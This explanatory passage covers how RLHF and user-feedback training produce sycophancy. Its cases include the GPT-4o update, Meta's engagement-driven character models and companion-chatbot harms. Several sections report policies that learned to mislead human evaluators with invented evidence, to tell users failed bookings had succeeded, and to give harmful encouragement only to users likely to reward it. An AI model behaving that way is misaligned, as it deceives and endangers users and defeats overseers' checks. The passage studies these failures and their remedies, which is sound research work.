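The April update combined several changes that engineers had tested separately, including changes to user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

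Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how the changes could still cause sycophancy together, suppose that when a user is wrong, a correction earns 0.4 points more total reward than an answer that agrees, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.15. The correction still leads by 0.25 after any one change, but all three together put the agreeing answer 0.05 ahead, so training then pushes the policy toward agreeing with the user.

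OpenAI established what it had changed and when, and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, but it only suspected the cause. In its second account, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". It published neither the weights of the signals nor a comparison of policies trained with and without the thumbs data. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

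The accounts also leave unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. The first says that OpenAI already used this data to teach its models, while the second describes an additional reward based on it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, who believed this was the first separate reward built from thumbs data and thought that any use of thumbs-up data was risky. Both accounts can be right if earlier models learned from thumbs data less directly.

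Some of ChatGPT's sycophancy may predate the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The rollback may therefore have removed only the sycophancy that the update added.

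### What the checks showed before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

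OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it in A/B tests, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The tests were a weaker check than they seemed because the policy had just been trained on a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests measured the same kind of ratings, along with preferences between answers and usage patterns.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that a candidate known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour reportedly found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, human reviewers caught the problem before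 release and the company overruled them.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned to add an "alpha" phase for volunteers, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish known limitations with every incremental update. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. That may help with answers that users enjoy now and regret later, but it does little about false beliefs that users never learn are false.

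### How a small bias grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and annotators compare two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the belief. If they choose the agreeing answer slightly more often, the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher, because that best predicts their choices. Training the policy against those scores then makes agreement more common.

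Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of this effect for a policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores $\Delta$ points more than every correction. If $p$ is the share of agreeing answers before training, $p'$ the share afterwards and $\beta$ the KL coefficient, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

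In an invented example, a policy agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and annotators pick the agreeing answer in 52% of mixed pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives $\Delta = \log(0.52/0.48) = 0.08$. With $\beta = 0.1$, one round multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.2. The table assumes that each round collects new rankings, retrains the reward model and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy.

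| Round | Mixed pairs in which annotators choose agreement | Policy's answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20% |
| 1 | 52% | 36% |
| 2 | 52% | 55% |
| 3 | 52% | 73% |
| 4 | 52% | 86% |

New rankings don't help, because the same people judge the same kind of pair in the same way, and the new reward model learns the same lead of 0.08 points. Hiring more annotators would only make the estimate of 52% more precise. If the penalty were always measured from the original supervised model, the share would stay at 36%, which limits the damage but doesn't repair it. Unlike the simulated gold model, these annotators can be wrong, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still favour agreement.

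The amount of amplification also depends on how often the policy agrees with false beliefs at the start. A policy that starts at 1% reaches only 2.2% after one round. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks.

They also show why a cautious trial run can be misleading. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the rest of the time, so corrections have a much higher average. Training with a KL coefficient of 2 reduces agreement, but training with a coefficient of 1 increases it, because the lower coefficient allows stronger optimisation, which gives more weight to the rare agreeing answers that score 3. In experiments with several models and data sets, they found that rewards favoured agreement on a good share of prompts, and that this bias predicted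 which way the policy would drift.

### Whether people's rankings favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a bias in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic published from its 2022 project. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

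Any one feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, other things being equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances with annotators.

The team then tested the reward model from Claude 2's training on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the team had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who judged the same kind of pair without internet access mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions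 got harder.

During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user hoped to hear and to repeat a user's mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of N answers from another policy made repeated mistakes less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so rankings can't be the only source.

Recent work by Meta researchers finds a weaker and more uneven bias. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly each answer validated the user's claim in three sets of human comparisons:

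| Data set | Who ranked the answers | Chosen answer validates more | Chosen answer validates less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

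The remaining pairs were ties. Much of the difference came from users who were right and deserved agreement. But on false claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. Of the three groups, the Arena voters are most like ChatGPT users pressing the thumbs-up button, because they judge answers to their own questions.

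Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators don't simply like flattery. But rewarding deserved agreement can still lead to sycophancy. If most users in a data set are right, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when users are wrong.

### Answers that get past the evaluators

In the worked example, the evaluators' bias stayed at 52%, but training can also make their judgement worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks with known correct answers, then asked people to judge the outputs. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the policy wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it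 and could run their own tests.

The team used PPO with a reward that imitated human judgement. Correctness barely improved on either task, but approval rose:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
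| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's output. Nobody had instructed the policies to mislead. On the passages, they learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for a wrong answer. Their wrong programs became harder to read but passed all the tests an evaluator typically wrote, which numbered three to five.

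Wen and colleagues ran only one round, but their figures suggest how accurate the labels for a second round would be. If five people judged each answer independently at the rates in the first row, a majority would approve about a third of the wrong answers before training and about three-quarters afterwards. Majority voting makes labels more accurate when each person is usually right, but less accurate once a policy has learned to fool most people.

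### Training on simulated thumbs

Ratings from users carry a further risk, because a policy often has information about the user who will judge it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a training loop in which another language model simulates the users. In each round, the simulated users talked with the current policy and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the policy on these ratings, using a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

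The policy started as Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose behaviour was almost entirely good. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use when users wanted to hear that, and telling users who couldn't see the error message that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so the experiment shows how training on bad feedback changes a policy, but not how many real users would give such feedback.

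A policy can learn to give harmful encouragement even if few users reward it. In conversations about personal problems, the team had only 2% of users reward such encouragement. The policy learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. A paid annotator is usually harder to exploit this way, because the policy has no information about who will rank its answer.

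Standard tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The trained policies scored much like the original on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy benchmarks, and adding safety data to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in several settings, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. OpenAI's new sycophancy evaluations could miss behaviour this selective, although the April update was sycophantic enough for the company to notice within days.

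Memory gives a policy more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 finished models on questions from invented users and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. These results support OpenAI's suspicion about memory, though profiles of real users are probably less neat.

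### Changing the instructions, the raters or the reward

Better instructions are the easiest remedy. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an automated judge, using rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose values likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, a second rubric rewarded the opposite.

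After 1,000 training steps, policies trained with the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the second kind and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap between the two kinds had been 0.3 points after ten steps and was still growing. Wording matters, but even rubrics that rewarded the opposite of these values lowered sycophancy only one point below the neutral judge's level. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving human annotators concrete criteria and examples instead of words like "helpful", because people who share values may read such words differently.

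The evidence on choosing raters is less direct. Community Alignment's nearly even split suggests that a broader pool of raters, asked a different question, would pass on less bias, but its prompts and answers also differed from those of the other data sets. Raters' working conditions may also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that prolonged strain could change what raters reward, regardless of what the user believes, and proposes a way to audit for this effect.

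Developers can also leave the rankings alone and correct the reward. Sharma and colleagues did this by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation the reward model scored. Best-of-N selection then gave less sycophantic answers, though there was room for more improvement. When choosing the best of 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic policy on the hardest misconceptions, the uncorrected reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always favoured the truth picked one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets of 4,096 contained no truthful answer.

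Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising, which is a penalty on agreement. In the worked example, subtracting 0.08 points from the scores of agreeing answers would keep their share at 20%. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so a developer needs a way to identify those cases.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty by having a grader compare the answer to a prompt with new answers to the same prompt with the user's stated opinion removed. If the substance differs, the original answer scores as sycophantic. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for 89 behaviours, including this one. The researchers first set the weights to match rankings made by the models they were training, and the fitted reward favoured sycophancy. When they penalised sycophancy instead and retrained the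 models on the answers that scored highest under the new reward, the models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics absent from training.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward for their tasks instead of a reward that imitated human judgement. Those policies gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled the evaluators far less often.

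## Meta's social chat characters, 2024 to 2025

Wen and colleagues could train on the true reward because their tasks had correct answers, which a chat with an invented character doesn't have. When Meta built a training loop for such chats, its goal was to increase how much people used the product, which it could measure. *CharacterFlywheel* documents 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users give a character a name, traits and instructions, and can share it with other people.

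Meta developed the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. Each later round included a randomised test on the product's users, so the results show whether a higher reward score changed what people did.

### One round, from user traffic to A/B test

A round starts with conversations between users and the latest version of the model. Meta filters them for safety and privacy, then removes near-duplicates, which it finds by turning each prompt into a list of numbers and grouping prompts with similar lists. It also balances the sample so that at least 10% of the examples are first turns and no character supplies more than 3%.

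Trained annotators then rank alternative responses by how engaging they are. Some read a finished conversation and judge only the last turn, while others chat with a character and judge every turn. Annotators also rewrite poor responses and flag common faults, such as needless refusals and stock phrases. In separate sessions, they gently test whether a character sticks to its description. Meta filters the ranked pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer responses just because they are longer or have more emojis.

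Meta trains two reward models on these rankings, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The pointwise model, which scores single responses, guides the training. The pairwise model provides an additional check when Meta evaluates new versions. Smaller models predict user behaviour, such as whether someone will press thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes.

In rejection sampling, Meta keeps the highest-scoring response to a prompt only if its score passes a threshold. Some responses come from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in parallel but didn't deploy. Supervised training again starts from Llama 3.1. It uses the selected responses, along with safety examples, tool-use examples and examples from Llama 3.1's own supervised training. Meta then does a short DPO run, mainly to make urgent fixes to safety and style.

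The last training step is online reinforcement learning, which Meta had left out of Llama 3. The team first used a version of DPO that generates new pairs during training. It later switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. With both methods, the policy generates only the next response, and the earlier turns stay fixed.

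Before release, Meta runs standard benchmarks, measures faults such as refusals and preachiness, and calculates a reward-model win rate. This is the share of prompts on which the reward model prefers the new version's response to the old version's. In the A/B test, Meta typically gives the new version to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, and compares the two groups over seven days on two measures:

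$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}} Y_{i,d}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[S_i>0]}$$

Here $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ engaged with the product in period $d$ and 0 otherwise, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of periods, and $S_i$ is the user's total engagement, such as the number of messages sent. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which an average user engages. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once.

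Depth can rise without anyone chatting more. Suppose 500 people send an average of 20 messages each, and a new version drives away 100 who would have sent only two each. The other 400 still send 9,800 of the original 10,000 messages, so depth rises by 22.5%, from 20 messages per person to 24.5. Breadth falls, which is a good reason to report both.

### What the A/B tests found

The table gives each released version's change in engagement against the production baseline, along with the pointwise reward model's win rates on prompts from users and on prompts from Meta's internal testing:

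| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
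| V13 | January 2025 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions gained in breadth, by up to 8.8%, and seven gained in depth, by up to 19.4%. V8 lost breadth and V12 lost depth, so six versions gained on both measures, not seven as the team's headline result states. Four of them (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved on both by more than the 95% margin of error. This is still a strong record for a loop whose reward model has no direct access to either measure.

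If each gain had lasted and added to the one before, breadth would have grown by about 21% and depth by about 74% over the eight releases. The true total is probably lower, because some of the engagement in a seven-day test can come from curiosity about a new version, and the largest measured gains tend to be partly luck. Meta also charts total growth in engagement since the launch, but doesn't credit all of it to the models.

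Some of the gain came from images. In V9, users could ask a character for an image, and Meta measured a 1.7% increase in breadth over a text-only version, which is as large as V9's entire gain. In V10, the model could also send images without being asked, and Meta calls this the main driver of that version's 2.1% increase, alongside other improvements. The policy learned from rankings when to send an image, so the loop contributed, but a new feature might have attracted people even with the old training method. The clearest evidence that better text increased engagement therefore comes from V11 onwards.

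Before launch, Meta relied mainly on human comparisons. Evaluators preferred V2 to GPT-4o 38.5% of the time, and V7 to GPT-4o 46.2% of the time. They preferred each version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, but the reward model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. For V4, the estimate was 57.4% and the human result was 50.2%. Anthropic's reward models had similarly overestimated progress in 2022.

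Characters also became better at staying in role. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. Accuracy on MBPP, a test of short programming problems, fell from 70.0% in V8 to 55.8% in V14, while scores on mathematics rose a little. Few people ask a chat character for code, so that loss would hardly affect the results of an engagement test.

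### The failure of V12

V12 had the highest reward-model win rate on user traffic, 70.7%, and the worst result for depth. On internal traffic, its win rate against the old version was only 43.7%. Meta attributes this to overoptimisation, meaning that the policy fitted the user traffic from which the reward model's training data was drawn instead of improving in general.

With V12, engagement depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and breadth didn't change. V12 clearly failed to improve engagement, but the evidence that it made engagement worse is weak. The paper also describes a spike in emoji use at V11 and V12, which Meta corrected by changing its annotation guidelines and data. However, in the paper's results table, 15.9% of V11 responses and 16.7% of V12 responses contain emojis, down from 20.2% in V10, so the spike may have appeared on a different set of prompts.

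Afterwards, Meta adopted a rule that the reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The rule works like a limit on step size. If the difference in score between the new response and the old one is normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 60% means an average gain of 0.25 standard deviations, and 65% means 0.39. Gao and colleagues' curves give a reason to stop early, since true quality peaks while the reward model's score is still rising. They don't say that the peak lies at 65%.

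Meta's results give little support for that number. V11 and V14 also exceeded 65% on user traffic, and they produced two of the three largest gains in depth and the two largest in breadth. On the scale above, V12's step was only about 16% longer than V14's. Among the seven versions other than V12, win rate and gain in breadth had a correlation of 0.85. A team that had always stopped at 60% might have avoided V12 but also lost much of the gains from V11 and V14.

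Meta says in the paper that V13 to V15 kept to the limit, but V14's pointwise win rate was 68.1%. Its pairwise win rate was 64.0%, against 66.8% for V12, so the limit may fit the pairwise model better. However, Meta published pairwise figures for only four versions, and elsewhere in the paper gives the limit as 70%.

V12 may also have failed for a different reason. In a later passage, the team cites the biases in user signals and the V12 failure as reasons to stop using those signals directly in reinforcement learning. This suggests that Meta trained V12 on predicted user reactions. If so, V12 changed what the policy was rewarded for as well as how far it moved, and we can't tell from the win rate alone which change caused the failure.

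The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. The reason for using it is also clearer, because a real improvement should carry over to prompts from another source, just as Bai and colleagues expected a real improvement to raise the score of a second reward model. Meta now treats a wide gap as a warning sign too. But the evidence for this sign also comes from a single failure. To find a reliable ceiling, a developer would have to save checkpoints from one training run at several win rates and A/B test each one.

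### How quickly the reward models became outdated

Meta retrained its reward models as new batches of rankings arrived, and tested each one on every batch. These are the pointwise model's accuracies on finished conversations:

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
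| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model correctly predicted annotators' choices on 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch, but only 57.2% of those from October, less than four weeks later. Retraining raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%. By the measure used earlier for Llama 2's near-ties, the retrained model's predictions gave about ten times as much information about those choices as the September model's. On October comparisons from live chats, the September model was right 50.3% of the time, no better than chance.

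Noisy labels can't be the main cause of the drop, because a model trained on October's rankings could predict them well. The September model's accuracy dropped once and then stayed level, which doesn't quite fit the obvious explanation, a moving policy. If the reward model grew less accurate as the policy moved further away, it should have done worse on December's batch than on October's.

Differences between batches, such as the mix of conversations or a new feature, probably matter too. V10, which began sending images unprompted, came out between the September and October batches. Meta reports that it kept its annotation guidelines consistent, and concludes that each batch contains fairly distinct patterns of preference. Variety across batches may help a model do better on the next batch, since the November model scored 61.9% on December's data, higher than either earlier model scored on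 the batch that followed it.

Training on new batches didn't reduce accuracy on old ones, so Meta had good reason to pool its data, as Wolf and colleagues recommend. Meta released V11 a week after the October batch and saw an 18.2% gain in depth, which suggests that a reward model can be useful even when it is only slightly better than chance on the next batch. As in Mutual-Taught, averaging over many prompts may let a weak signal move the update in the right direction.

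In a separate experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each pair and trained reward models on different selections of the labels. Against one annotator's choice per pair, the models' pointwise accuracy hardly differed from the 59.0% of a baseline without this training. These single labels were too noisy to show whether training had worked, but on pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Single labels were good enough for training, since a model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs.

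### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

Training prompts, like reward models, can go out of date. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the policy trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. For comparison, switching from online DPO to GRPO increased breadth by 1.52%.

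A prompt here includes the whole conversation so far, and in older conversations an earlier version of the model wrote the replies. A policy trained on them learns to continue chats unlike its own. Anthropic saw a related effect in 2022, when its policies did worse after their own earlier turns than after another model's. Meta's test doesn't isolate this effect, because newer traffic also contains newer characters, topics and users. That may not matter much to a developer, since current traffic supplies all of these together.

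Meta wanted to find the current prompts that were difficult for its policy. It first looked for prompts with low average reward. However, the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a low average may reflect the prompt rather than the quality of the responses. In Meta's data, longer conversations received systematically lower scores, and choosing by average score over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four.

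The team switched to prompts on which the policy's responses varied most in score. Variance depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, and a prompt gives GRPO no training signal if every response gets the same score. But a reward model may also score similar responses very differently when its predictions for a prompt are uncertain, so high variance doesn't prove that a prompt is difficult.

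A policy can also copy unwanted style from the conversation history. To reduce emoji use, Meta removed all emojis from the text its reward model scored, so that they could not directly raise a response's score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta suggests that the policy imitates the style of earlier turns and that training amplified this. That is plausible, but emojis may also accompany an enthusiastic tone that the reward model scores highly. Training on prompts with the emojis removed would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

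Meta now cleans the prompts as well as the reward model's data. A program that removes overused phrases such as "OMG" from the supervised data and the reinforcement learning prompts cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. The reward model caused another fault by preferring English responses even when the user had written in Hindi. Extra rankings corrected this bias and, together with new training examples, reduced replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

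### Why users' reactions made a poor reward

Users' reactions are plentiful and free to collect. In a small study, Meta found that predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up agreed well with its preference model. It still decided not to use these predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, because a policy could exploit them in several ways.

People often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores long answers above useful questions. They also tend to react at the end of a chat, when both sides exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor learns to score flattery highly. Meta compares this to the sycophantic ChatGPT update. Some kinds of chat also attract more positive reactions than others, so a predictor can score well by recognising romantic role-play without assessing the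 response. It can also rely on how happy the user seemed before the response.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a policy that did train on such a signal, with rewards for responses that users were likely to mark with a "love" reaction. Developers compared a baseline with versions that weighted the signal moderately and aggressively, each on at least a million live prompts. Love reactions rose with the weight. But the aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which fits the pattern Meta describes, since people show affection when they say goodbye.

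Meta used its predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up only to rank candidate responses in rejection sampling, where a policy has less opportunity to exploit errors in those predictions.

### Engagement as a training goal

An A/B test can reveal a reward model's mistakes about engagement, as it did with V12, but not whether engagement was the right goal. A version that kept people chatting by making it harder to stop would pass every stage of this loop, because annotators choose the more engaging response, one of the signals in rejection sampling predicts whether the user will write again, and the final test counts days and messages.

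Meta says the product is meant for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but the paper reports no measure of users' well-being. People may send more messages because a character has become funnier or more consistent, because it refuses less often, or because they feel unable to leave.

Critics argue that companion products encourage the second kind of use. Torney (2025) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that companion chatbots constantly validate users' emotions and ask follow-up questions to prolong conversations, and that these techniques work especially well on teenagers. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a similar cycle in which a chat has no natural end, each validating response invites another message, and emotional reliance grows with use. A reward for engagement would strengthen any of these behaviors that the policy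 already had, although neither source studied Meta's training loop.

Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but a handful of cases can't show that the training caused the harm. Lawsuits offer more examples, but they don't establish the cause either. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI, a rival company, designed its products to put engagement ahead of children's well-being. According to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, an October 2026 filing quotes chatbots encouraging self-harm, but it isn't clear how those chats came about. The company has said that it prioritises users' safety.

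Experimental evidence of harm from ordinary use is weaker. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and others to play word games. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks, but not after three. These results are somewhat reassuring about moderate use, but less informative about people who choose to chat for hours, who contribute most to depth.

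A developer could measure welfare in the same A/B tests. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran an experiment on how different uses of ChatGPT affect people, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questionnaires they used for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence scale covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Someone who felt that way would probably return every day and send many messages, which Meta's two measures would count as success even though the questionnaire would show harm.

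### Meta's safeguards

Meta also used safety classifiers to screen new characters, live conversations and training traffic. It rejected a character if it failed any required rule, blocked unsafe prompts and responses, and released a model only after automated tests and a red-teaming review. These checks can stop a character from saying something forbidden, but they don't detect when a user spends too long with a character that says nothing wrong. The paper reports the rate of needless refusals for each version but not the rate of unsafe responses, so readers can't tell whether safety changed as engagement rose.

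The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that an internal Meta document, revealed in 2025, had allowed chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Teenagers could use Meta's products from the age of 13, and Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* describes characters in those products that acted like companions, such as "Big sis Billie". *CharacterFlywheel* refers to the people in its A/B tests only as "eligible users".

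In October 2025, after the last of the 15 versions, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) set out Meta's protections for teenagers. Teenagers could chat only with a limited group of characters, on subjects such as sport and education but not romance, and the characters were designed not to encourage self-harm or disordered eating. Parents could limit a teenager's use of the app, including time with AI characters, to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta also promised to let parents block characters and see the topics of conversations.

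Before those new controls arrived, Meta announced in January 2026 that it was suspending teenagers' access to its characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The pause also covers people who say they are adults but whom Meta's software identifies as likely teenagers. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* notes that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) reports investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general.

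Teenagers can still use Meta's general assistant. Meta has since added alerts for parents when a child discusses suicide or self-harm with it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October 2026, Meta also began to show parents the topics of their children's chats, though not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Of these measures, only the time limit directly restrains engagement, and a parent has to set it. For adults, Mosseri and Wang announced no equivalent limit and no change in what the characters are trained to maximise.

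## Computer-use agents whose results can be checked

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates software for its user. It receives an instruction, such as "rename these receipts by date", and a screenshot. It replies with a click, some typing or a command, then receives the next screenshot. When it stops, a program can often check whether the files have the right names. Developers call such a program, or a model that does the same job, a verifier.

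A program that checks results has two advantages over a reward model trained on rankings. Its accuracy doesn't depend on which policy made the attempt, so it needn't be retrained every few weeks as Meta's reward models were. It also doesn't share the policy's factual errors. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), agents practise on copies of websites, and a program checks each attempt by querying the copy's database. If an agent wrongly reports that it has placed an order, the database will contain no record of one. Meta had used the same principle when it ran Llama 3's code before training on it.

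Such programs are slow and expensive to write, however, so developers often rely on model judges for at least part of the loop.

### One round of UI-TARS-2

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes its loop in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Each round has four steps:

1. The newest model attempts tasks, either alone or with a human annotator.
2. A filter marks each attempt as good or bad.
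3. Good attempts join the examples for supervised training. Bad ones join the data for continued pre-training, a broad mixture in which agent data is only a small part.
4. ByteDance retrains the model on the updated data, with continued pre-training first, then supervised training, then reinforcement learning. The resulting model makes the next attempts.

Continued pre-training takes place less often than the other two stages.

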